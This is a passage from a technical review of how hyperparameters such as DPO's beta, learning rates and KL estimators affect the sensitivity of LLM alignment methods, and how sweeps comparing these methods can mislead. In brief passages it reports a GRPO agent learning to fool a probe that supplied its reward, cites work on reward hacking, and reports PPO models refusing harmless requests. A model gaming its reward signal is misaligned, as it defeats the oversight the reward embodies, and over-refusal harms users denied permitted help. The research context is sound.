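The slope is steepest at the start, where its size is $\beta/2$. If beta is at most $2\tau$, the slope is at or below the tolerance from the first step, so training doesn't change the model. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As beta increases past $2\tau$, the margin rises to a peak and then declines. Setting the margin's derivative with respect to beta to zero, and writing $v$ for $\beta/\tau-1$, gives $\log v = 1+1/v$. The solution is $v\approx3.59$, which puts the peak at a beta of about $4.6\tau$. Past the peak, the logarithm grows too slowly to offset the falling $1/\beta$.

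With a tolerance of 0.0006, the dead zone ends at a beta of 0.0012. The margin is about 424 at a beta of 0.002, peaks at about 464 at 0.00276, and falls to about 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The margin at 0.002 is only about eight times the margin at 0.1, although on the usual reading it should be fifty times as large. Lowering beta from 0.00276 to 0.002 also reduces the margin.

### The test on Qwen3-4B

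Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B with SGD on HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, using the same learning rate throughout. At betas of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, the final KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word), averaged over five seeds, was 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54. The model moved furthest at an intermediate beta, as the formula predicts. The initial gradients were proportional to beta within about 2%, but that result is mostly a check on the code, because the algebra guarantees proportionality when the margin is zero.

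A wider sweep covered 14 values of beta with one to five seeds each. The KL divergence peaked at about 1.00 per token near a beta of 0.0025 and fell to 0.01 at a beta of 0.3. For values of beta with several seeds, the standard deviation across seeds never exceeded 0.05, so beta affected how far the model moved much more than the seed did.

The formula reproduces the general shape but not the details. Kruzhilov chose the tolerance to match the observed peak, so the formula doesn't independently predict where the peak falls. The average margin at the peak was 152, while the formula gives about 429. A beta of 0.001 lies inside the dead zone, yet it moved the model further than a beta of 0.02 did (0.35 against 0.29 per token).

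The runs with small betas may have been unfinished. The tolerance combines the effects of noise in the updates, the planned decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. If the number of steps was the main limit, longer training would shift the peak to a lower beta, and a developer could not reuse 0.0025 in another project.

### Adaptive optimisers partly hide the effect

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, not plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. Multiplying every gradient by beta multiplies both the update and the divisor, so beta nearly cancels:

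$$\text{step} = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon/\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, computed without the factor of beta. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. It matters only when beta is so small that $\epsilon/\beta$ is comparable in size to the typical gradient. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, the model hardly changed at betas of $10^{-6}$ or below, but learned clearly at 0.001.

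Kruzhilov finds that the cancellation is almost complete for betas between 0.01 and 0.2, the range developers normally use. The peak therefore occurs mainly with SGD, and it probably explains little of the variation in published DPO sweeps that used Adam. But even with Adam, the effect of beta still depends on the rest of the training setup. A beta of 0.01 sets a target ten times further away than a beta of 0.1, and Adam takes steps of about the same size towards both, so a run of fixed length may reach the nearer target but not the further one.

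### Why losses at different betas are not comparable

A developer can't reliably spot an unfinished run from its DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin. For example, a margin of 100 at a beta of 0.01 and a margin of 50 at a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.31.

In the 14-value sweep, a pair with the average margin would have a loss of 0.52 at a beta of 0.0025 and 0.18 at a beta of 0.075. The lower beta moved the model about 15 times as far, measured by KL divergence. Choosing beta by the lowest loss would favour a run that barely changed the model.

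Two models can also have nearly the same loss and behave very differently. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with two settings, using four seeds for each. The first had a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the second had a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. The final losses on held-out data were 0.5210 and 0.5219, but the KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 per token, and the length-adjusted win rates against a fixed set of answers were 49% and 62%. The setting with the lower KL divergence had the higher win rate, so a larger divergence shouldn't count as success in itself.

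### What a joint sweep would separate

A beta sweep at one learning rate doesn't separate beta's effect on the target from its effect on the speed of training. Those two UltraFeedback settings show how to separate them. The product of beta and the learning rate was the same in both, so SGD took equally large first steps, and the difference in KL divergence came from the target. The smaller beta moved the model further, as the usual reading predicts.

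A joint sweep tries every beta with several learning rates, so it makes many such comparisons. The table shows the margins from Kruzhilov's formula, in which the tolerance is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and assumes a tolerance of 0.0006 at the original learning rate. The last column uses the original learning rate at a beta of 0.01 and keeps the product of beta and the learning rate constant.

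| Beta | Original learning rate | Doubled learning rate | Learning rate proportional to 1/beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 847 | 2,752 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 867 | 1,376 |
| 0.00276 | 464 | 762 | 997 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 348 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 58 | 28 |

Doubling the learning rate more than doubles the margin at a beta of 0.002 but raises it by only 14% at a beta of 0.1. In the last column, the peak disappears and the margin is exactly proportional to 1/beta, although a real run might end before reaching the largest margins. A developer who sees only the first column could wrongly conclude that DPO fails at a beta of 0.001, when the learning rate was too low for that beta.

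A sweep over beta may need a wide range of learning rates. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) derives that the best learning rate for DPO in a simplified setting is proportional to $1/\beta^2$. Lowering beta shrinks the gradient and moves the target farther away, and each effect contributes one factor of $1/\beta$. Under SGD, reducing beta from 0.1 to 0.01 could require a learning rate 100 times as high.

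Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by beta, which leaves the best model unchanged and makes the initial slope one half at every beta. After adjusting the learning rate to compensate, Kruzhilov found no significant difference in win rate between this version and ordinary DPO across eight pairs of runs (55.5% against 54.7%). A beta sweep at a single learning rate could still give the two versions different sensitivity scores, even though they differ only in how the learning rate is scaled.

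### Estimating the KL penalty in RLHF

In RLHF, the coefficient multiplies an explicit penalty, which programmers estimate from sampled answers. For each sampled token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. Three estimators are common:

$$K_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad K_3 = \rho-1-\log\rho$$

$K_1$ and $K_3$ both have the right average, and $K_3$ is usually less noisy. $K_2$ has a slightly wrong average.

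The program can subtract the penalty from the reward, so that training makes heavily penalised answers less likely, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. The correct gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla K\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first part, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. Tang and Munos (2025) work out what this means for each estimator in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The first part averages to zero for $K_1$, so $K_1$ gives the correct gradient in the reward but adds only noise in the loss. $K_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though $K_2$ is a biased estimate of the KL divergence itself. $K_3$ in the loss gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$,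 the divergence with the two models swapped. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results for the loss.

Suppose a model chooses between two words. In one case, the model gives the first word a 50% chance and the reference model gives it 25%. In the other, the model gives it 90% and the reference model gives it 10%. The table shows how strongly each version of the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, measured as the slope of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of the first word.

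| Estimator and position | Pull at 50% against 25% | Pull at 90% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| $K_2$ in the loss | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| $K_3$ in the reward | 0.02 | −0.40 |

$K_3$ in the loss is nearly right when the two models are close, but twice as strong as it should be when they are far apart. $K_3$ in the reward can push the model away from the reference model. In the case where the models are far apart, it penalises the rare word, which the reference model prefers, by 5.8 and the common word by only 1.3, so training makes the rare word even less likely.

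These differences affect widely used methods. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of training a critic, puts $K_3$ in the loss. RLOO and Reinforce++, two other algorithms without a critic, put $K_1$ in the reward, according to *SeRL* (2025). The paper's printed formulas invert the probability ratio, which makes $K_1$ average to minus the divergence. This is probably an error only in the text, but a reader would have to check the code to be sure.

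### What happens in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with four KL coefficients between 0.05 and 1. With the $K_3$ estimator in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. With $K_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at all but one coefficient, and Qwen was unstable at some. Training was stable with $K_1$ in the reward and with $K_3$ in the loss. A researcher who swept the coefficient only with $K_3$ in the reward could have judged the whole method fragile because of a small implementation choice.

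$K_1$ in the reward scored higher than the other stable version. At a coefficient of 0.05, the average relative gains in Qwen's accuracy were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike its training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients should be the default.

The comparison has the same weakness as a beta sweep at one learning rate. Lower coefficients generally gave better scores in these experiments, so a version with a weaker pull toward the reference model would have an advantage at the same coefficient. $K_1$ in the reward may have scored best partly because its pull was weaker. Comparing the versions at the same distance from the reference model would be fairer.

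Tang and Munos compared $K_3$ in the loss with the correct gradient by plotting reward against KL divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a coefficient of 0.001, the two methods traced similar curves, probably because the model stayed close to the reference model. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it initially differed from greatly. There, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $K_3$ made little progress. The choice of estimator therefore matters most at small coefficients and in long runs, where the model can move furthest.

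A subtler error is to calculate the penalty separately for each token, which leaves out that token's effect on later ones. Accounting for this effect reduced the divergence faster in the imitation experiment. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise differently, by averaging over all possible next tokens at each step instead of using only the sampled one.

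### Reward scale, training length and the reference model

Even with the right gradient, the effect of a KL coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards. The best solution depends on the reward divided by the coefficient, $r/\lambda$, so multiplying all rewards by ten is equivalent to dividing the coefficient by ten. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With a coefficient of 1, the best model solves the problem about 40% of the time. Lowering the coefficient to 0.1 or raising the reward to 10 increases that to more than 99.9%.

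Reward scale affects how fast the policy changes as well as the target it moves toward, much as beta does in DPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient nearly vanishes when a prompt's sampled answers all earn similar rewards after the KL penalty. GRPO removes the overall scale by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. If the KL penalty is in the loss, multiplying all the rewards by ten has no effect on the updates. A KL coefficient tuned for GRPO therefore doesn't carry over to an algorithm that uses raw rewards.

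Training length and learning rate can restrain a model even when the KL coefficient is small. In *PAIR* (2026), a learned probe supplied the reward for a GRPO agent. Learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and above drove that reward to its ceiling within 100 steps, while a rate of $3\times10^{-7}$ was slow enough that the agent didn't learn to fool the probe in 500 steps. A KL coefficient of 0.01 made training smoother than a coefficient of zero, but a sweep over it at $10^{-6}$ might have found no good value. KL divergence also depends on the number of answers in each group, with smaller groups leading to a larger divergence in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025).

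The reference model can also change during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers training in several rounds, where the result of each round becomes the next reference model. After $k$ rounds, the best solution is the same as for one round with the KL coefficient divided by $k$, so four rounds at 0.1 have the same target as one round at 0.025. In experiments, the two approaches gave similar scores from the reward model, but replacing the reference model gave significantly higher true reward, so models with the same theoretical target can still differ because of how they were trained.

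Two papers can use the same KL coefficient for different purposes. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used 0.04 to penalise distance from a fixed reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses 0.04 for its GRPO baseline, but penalises distance from the recent copy of the model that generated the answers. This penalty limits how quickly the model changes without limiting how far it can eventually move from its starting point.

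### What to report

Two sweeps over the KL coefficient or beta are comparable only if their authors report enough to show what the numbers controlled. For either method, this means:

- the optimiser, learning rate and its schedule, batch size and number of steps, preferably with results at several learning rates;
- the reference model, and whether it changed during training;
- the KL divergence each run reached, with its formula, the prompts used to measure it, and whether it is per token or per answer.

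A reported KL value needs a formula because papers use different names for the same divergence. Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" for the divergence that Shah and colleagues call "forward KL". Stating whether the value is per token or per answer is just as important, since a KL of 0.83 per token adds up to 166 over a 200-token answer.

A report of an RLHF sweep also needs to state the KL estimator, whether the KL term is in the reward or the loss, the scale and any normalisation of the rewards, and the number of answers per prompt. Verma also recommends recording how the software combines the losses of individual tokens, because the same recipe gives different results in three popular libraries with different defaults.

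A researcher can plot each run's score against the coefficient and, separately, against the KL divergence the run reached. If two methods differ when plotted against the coefficient but not against KL divergence, the difference may come from how far the same coefficient lets each model move from its reference model, which a developer can correct by choosing another value.

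## Sweeps that compare alignment methods

To find out which of several methods is most fragile, a researcher has to sweep all of them on the same model and data. Each method should also get a similar chance to do well. This is hard because methods have different numbers of hyperparameters, and a good value for one method can be a thousand times too large for another.

### DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on one model

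Ahrabian and colleagues designed their sweep for developers who can't run a broad search. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a collection of preference pairs about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, a separate collection. Testing on different prompts roughly imitates a public release, after which users make similar requests in different words. A small, older reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers.

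All three methods started from the same SFT model, which had itself won a small sweep. For each method, the team tried one and three passes through the data, a shared list of learning rates, and these values of the method's own hyperparameters:

| Method | Values tried | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | beta from 0.01 to 0.5 | 5 |
| LN-DPO | beta from 1.0 to 3.5 | 6 |
| SimPO | beta from 1.0 to 2.5, gamma from 0.5 to 1.6 | 24 |

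At their best settings, SimPO's average score was only 2.7% above DPO's, and LN-DPO's was 0.3% above. The answers differed more in length, with DPO's averaging 120 tokens and SimPO's 23% fewer. SimPO's total KL divergence from the SFT model per answer was 21% lower than DPO's, and LN-DPO's was 26% lower. Divided by average answer length, the divergence was about 0.46 per token for DPO, 0.47 for SimPO and 0.40 for LN-DPO, so per token SimPO stayed no closer to the SFT model than DPO did.

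DPO did worse against SimPO at the 75th-percentile settings, and its average over the whole grid was lower than that of either of the other two methods. But in the top 10% of each method's runs, DPO had the lowest KL divergence. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute this to the many DPO runs that never improved on the SFT model. A run that leaves the SFT model unchanged has a divergence of zero, so a low KL is a good sign only if the score has gone up.

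The grids make it hard to say how much of DPO's decline comes from DPO itself. DPO's largest beta was 50 times its smallest, while SimPO's was only 2.5 times its smallest. A wider range is likely to include more bad values, and if most of the failed runs had a beta of 0.3 or 0.5, a narrower range would have made DPO look much steadier. Ahrabian and colleagues sensibly widened each range until the results levelled off or became extremely variable, but SimPO's range still lay close to values that Meng and colleagues had already found to work, so SimPO benefited from their earlier tuning.

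SimPO also had nearly five times as many hyperparameter combinations as DPO. This has little effect on the 75th-percentile score, but it would put SimPO's best score ahead by roughly half a standard deviation or more even if the settings made no difference. That could explain SimPO's small lead.

Ahrabian and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used, and each point in their plots is a single run, so the plots can't separate the effect of the settings from luck. The compute required explains why: the experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours, or two weeks on the team's cluster of 256 GPUs, and five seeds per setting would have taken ten weeks. They also didn't count harmful answers separately, although both datasets concern safety. A low score could mean that a setting made the model less safe, or only that the reward model rated its answers lower for other reasons.

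### The best beta depends on the model and the data

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods that train directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. They tried at least six values of beta for each method, usually with three or four learning rates, which took 651 GPU-days.

Tuning removed most of the differences between methods. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods beat the reference summaries between 90% and 93% of the time, and the eighth, ASFT, did so 87% of the time. One difference remained on an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow general instructions. Four of the methods, including DPO and SimPO, are pairwise, which means that their loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The other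 four are pointwise and push each answer's score up or down separately. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, which would happen by chance one time in 70. The pairwise methods also stayed ahead when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, so their lead doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

The researchers conclude that the tuned methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. That is a little too strong, since a pairwise method called ORPO came first overall on the 8-billion-parameter model, and two others came first on tests with Mistral 7B. But no method was best in every setting, and the best beta for DPO varied widely.

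It moved much further in an experiment with unreliable preferences. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on addition and subtraction problems that it already solved in all eight attempts. Because every answer was correct, they had the model pick the better of two correct answers and built DPO's preference pairs from its choices. They then tested the trained model on harder problems, of which the original model solved 10.6%.

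With the usual beta of 0.1, DPO cut accuracy to 5.1%. Accuracy rose with every increase in beta, to 6.5% at 0.3, 8.8% at 0.5, 12.8% at 2 and 13.6% at 5. The sweep tested no beta above 5, so a higher one might do better. Plain supervised fine-tuning on correct answers reached 14.6%, slightly above DPO's best result.

Hiss and colleagues suspect that the preferences were mostly noise, and the model's rankings agreed only weakly with those of a much larger model (an average rank correlation of 0.15). If so, a high beta helped because it kept the model from fitting those preferences too closely. They don't report how many seeds they used for this sweep, but the fall from 10.6% to 5.1% is too large to be explained by random sampling on the test, which should move the difference by only about one point with 200 questions and eight attempts at each.

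The table collects DPO's best beta from both studies.

| Source | Model | Training data | Betas tried | Best beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Reddit summaries | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | General instructions | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.003 |
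| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Mistral 7B | General instructions | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | Mathematics | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Hiss and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | Arithmetic, self-judged | 0.1 to 5 | 5 |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, and the learning rate varied too. But the largest value is more than 1,600 times the smallest, and the two ranges that contain them barely overlap. A researcher who swept from 0.001 to 0.1 on the self-judged arithmetic data might have found no setting that helped and concluded that DPO doesn't work.

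With the same loss function, DPO scored higher when its preference labels were better. Hiss and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the model scored 67.8% before DPO. After DPO, it scored 67.7% with randomly chosen pairs, 69.3% when the model judged its own answers, and 75.5% when a 30-billion-parameter model judged them.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) found that the best KL coefficient for PPO in RLHF depended on the reward model. Small coefficients hurt performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but not with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model probably stayed accurate for answers further from its training data, so the language model could safely move further from its starting point. The models are from the Llama 2 generation, so the exact values are now mostly of historical interest.

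The reference model can also affect the spread. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) compares aligning a model before and after distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In sweeps of the KL coefficient with GRPO, aligning first gave higher rewards and much less variation. The paper's explanation is that the larger reference model still gives some probability to rare good answers that the smaller one has lost. With DPO, the variation over 20 seeds was about the same in either order. GRPO learns from answers the model samples, so it can't reinforce a good answer that never appears, while DPO's training pairs supply the answers in advance.

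A sensitivity score describes a method together with its data, its reference model and, in RLHF, its reward model. A developer who changes any of these can't assume the old score still applies.

### PPO, GRPO and safety

Few of these sweeps measure safety directly, but Ivison and colleagues did so when they used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 preference datasets. The model's safety score was 91.8 before this training. It rose to 93.1 with the best datasets and fell to 58.1 with votes collected in 2024 from volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. The volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Changing the dataset while still using DPO moved the safety score by as much as 35 points.

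They also compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, and PPO's models scored an average of 2.3 points higher on safety. All of that lead came from an earlier set of Chatbot Arena votes, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. PPO may produce safer models than DPO when the preferences reward unsafe answers, but one dataset is weak evidence for this.

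A model can also become less useful by refusing too much. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), the PPO model's refusals of harmless requests rose steeply once the KL divergence passed 6, so the researchers tuned the KL coefficient to keep the divergence below that. If refusals jump at a particular divergence, two neighbouring coefficients can give very different models, and a sweep scored only on reward could miss the jump. The researchers tuned nothing else for PPO, but they found the limit on their evaluation data, which gave PPO some advantage.

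Researchers sometimes leave unstable runs out of their main results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes sweeps of PPO and GRPO on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and on Reddit summaries. Its main figure uses the runs with the highest reward gains among those with smooth learning curves. The two PPO runs with the highest gains were too noisy to qualify and appear only in the appendix. This selection is reasonable in a paper that tests a theory about the best achievable reward, but it would hide how fragile a method is.

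PPO's complexity has also led researchers to look for simpler forms of reinforcement learning. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO is poorly suited to RLHF and that REINFORCE, an older algorithm without a critic, can replace it. They reasoned that PPO's extra parts exist to control noisy updates, which are less of a problem for a model that already writes well. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* extends the comparison to sixteen algorithms with extensive sweeps. Dropping the critic removes its hyperparameters, but the remaining ones may still be hard to set.

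### Methods meant to need less tuning

Several variants of DPO are meant to spare developers the search for a good beta. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested DPO on Mistral 7B at several values of beta. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO did relatively well at 0.01 and much worse at every other value they tried, sometimes falling below the SFT model. The training curves and the results on held-out preference pairs looked similar across these values, so a developer would have needed a separate test to spot the bad settings.

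One remedy is to adjust beta automatically during training. A method called beta-DPO sets a new value for each batch of examples:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin, scaled by $\beta_0$, and $M_0$ is a running average of this quantity over earlier batches. Beta rises when a batch has unusually large margins and falls when they are small. The method also discards pairs with unusual margins, keeping a share $\rho$ of all pairs. Instead of one fixed beta, the developer has to choose a starting value $\beta_0$, the strength of the adjustment $\alpha$, and $\rho$.

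The evidence that beta-DPO makes training steadier is poor. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives at fixed settings, using five seeds for each. On GSM8K, beta-DPO averaged 45.8% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, against 49.8% and 2.3 points for DPO. Neither difference is significant with so few seeds, but both are the opposite of what we would expect from a method that should need less careful tuning.

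Another variant, epsilon-DPO, adjusts beta separately for each pair. It estimates whether a slightly higher or lower beta would make the model separate the two answers more clearly, and moves beta a small step in that direction. The estimate reuses outputs that DPO already computes, so it adds little computation. The developer chooses the starting beta and the step size, epsilon. The starting beta may matter less than in DPO because beta can move away from it, but epsilon then determines how fast it moves.

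Liao and colleagues propose a method of their own, RMiPO, which adjusts SimPO's gamma instead:

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta_{\text{pmi}})}$$

$\Delta_{\text{pmi}}$ estimates how much more closely the preferred answer is tied to the prompt than the rejected one. Pairs with an obvious difference get a small target, and confusing pairs get a large one. This replaces one value of gamma with two limits and keeps beta. It could save work if the same limits suit many models, but a good average score on one set of tests wouldn't show that they do.

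SimPER goes further and removes beta, gamma and the reference model. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -\,\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)^{1/|y_w|} + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^{1/|y_l|}$$

Each term in SimPER's loss is a kind of average probability per token, so training makes the preferred answer's tokens more likely and the rejected answer's less likely. SimPER has fewer hyperparameters, but because its loss has no reference model, the learning rate and the length of training have to limit how far the model moves from its starting point, and the developer still sets both.

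Leaving a coefficient out of a formula can also fix it at 1. ORPO and ASFT originally had no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one, tuned it, and compared the results with the same methods at a beta of 1 and their best learning rate. On Reddit summaries, ORPO's win rate rose by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. On general instructions with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. ASFT's implicit beta of 1 had been a bad choice that wasn't visible in the formula. SimPER may involve a similar choice, since its exponents could also be multiplied by a coefficient.

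IPO replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ has the role of beta. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO at one setting ended with margins of 785, 2,219, 152 and 348 for four seeds. With IPO, the margins were 4.9, 6.0, 4.9 and 7.1, close to the target of 5. DPO's margins can vary this much because its loss is already almost zero at the smallest of them. A larger margin doesn't necessarily change the model's behavior. On GSM8K, Li also found less variation with IPO (a standard deviation of 0.2 points, against 0.6 for DPO), but three seeds are too few to establish a difference of that size.

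IPO still needs tuning. Its best coefficient ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, a factor of 50, across the six combinations of model and data that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, while DPO's best beta varied by a factor of about 33. A method can be consistent between seeds and still depend heavily on its hyperparameter setting, and a fragility score that adds the two kinds of spread would hide that difference.

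### Unequal tuning

According to Ahrabian and colleagues, researchers commonly compare the best setting of a new method with a baseline at fixed default settings. The arithmetic experiment illustrates how much this can exaggerate an improvement. Hiss and colleagues also used the same self-judged data to train the model with their own variant of RRHF, a ranking method that learns from all eight answers to each question and imitates the best one. The resulting model solved 18.8% of the test problems, 5.2 points more than the tuned version of DPO they reported. If they had compared it with DPO at the usual beta of 0.1, the lead would have been 13.7 points, more than twice as large.

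Giving every method its default settings doesn't solve the problem either, because some defaults suit the task better than others. Li found that none of the 19 alternatives significantly beat DPO and that SimPO was 11.5 points worse. But Li ran SimPO with a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of at least 2 and a gamma of about half of beta. SimPO's target for the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' average log-probability per token is gamma divided by beta. To reach that target at the recommended ratio, the preferred answer's tokens must typically be about 1.6 times as likely as the rejected answer's, compared with about 148 times as likely at the values Li used.

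The same values worked well with a 7-billion-parameter model, where SimPO came first of the five methods tested, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li attributes part of this result to the larger model's ability to give answers in the required format. The ranking also depended on the test. With the smaller model, five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, the task they were trained on, but by only 0.5 points on a harder mathematics test.

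The alternatives' failure to beat DPO is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. Li corrected for 19 comparisons. With five seeds and DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, a method would need a true advantage of at least 5.5 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. ORPO was 4.1 points ahead and didn't pass. Some alternatives may well be better than DPO by enough to matter to developers.

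Li also found a bug that could invalidate any study of seed variance. The code never passed the seed to the data shuffler, which used the same default every time, so three DPO runs with different seeds each scored exactly 51.18%. With the bug fixed, three new seeds averaged 49.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A fragility score based on the faulty code would have made DPO look perfectly stable. The bug also casts doubt on the larger comparison, in which 12 of the 20 methods finished with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, yet the paper reports some variation in accuracy for every method.

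Small models make it affordable to run many seeds. The whole project's roughly 240 runs took 235 GPU hours and cost about $700. But the rankings at 3 billion parameters and below did not predict the ranking at 7 billion, so a cheap and statistically careful sweep of small models can still mislead a developer who plans to release a larger one. The ranking in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) may also not hold at other sizes, because all 3,500 of its runs, covering 17 algorithms, used a single model size.

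Even careful sweeps end up with unequal budgets. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried three learning rates with DPO but only one with SimPO. For Mistral 7B, they tried six values of beta with DPO, eleven with ORPO, and eight with SimPO, for which they also tried seven values of gamma. SimPO came first on one of the Mistral tests. If every method got the same number of runs, researchers would still have to choose the ranges. The most useful ranges come from earlier work, and there is usually more of it on an established method than on a new one.

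## Whether a spread in results measures complexity

Even a sweep that gives every method the same number of runs over well-chosen ranges shows only how much each method's results vary. To claim that this variation measures hidden complexity, a researcher needs a definition of complexity that doesn't depend on the variation. Complexity could plausibly be defined as the length of a method's full description, the details missing from its published description, or the information that tuning supplies.

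### Three meanings of hidden complexity

The most general definition of complexity comes from computer science. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of its shortest effective description, which *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) notes is usually impossible to compute. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) estimated a practical version for image classifiers. They counted the bits needed to reproduce a published result by an imagined expert who has just woken up after falling asleep on the day the test data appeared. (One bit answers one yes-or-no question.) ResNet-152, a well-known network, needed 729 bits. Arora and Zhang wanted to know how far such models had overfitted their test data, so they counted the whole description and not just the hidden part.

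A narrower definition counts only what is in the working code but not in the paper. The third definition counts what a developer learns by trying many settings and keeping one, which may be in neither the paper nor the code. These quantities can differ widely. For example, DPO's loss fits on one line, but its best value of beta has varied more than 1,600-fold between projects.

Sometimes nobody knows why results differ. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters trained without trouble on a reward that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Larger models in another study had stopped giving final answers under a similar reward. The paper argues that neither model size nor a reward for correct formatting explains the difference, and it does not settle on a cause.

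### What the PPO paper left out

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine changes in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper omitted or barely described, such as rescaling the rewards and clipping large gradients. They trained PPO and its predecessor TRPO on simulated robots with and without such changes, averaging each result over at least 80 agents.

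| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

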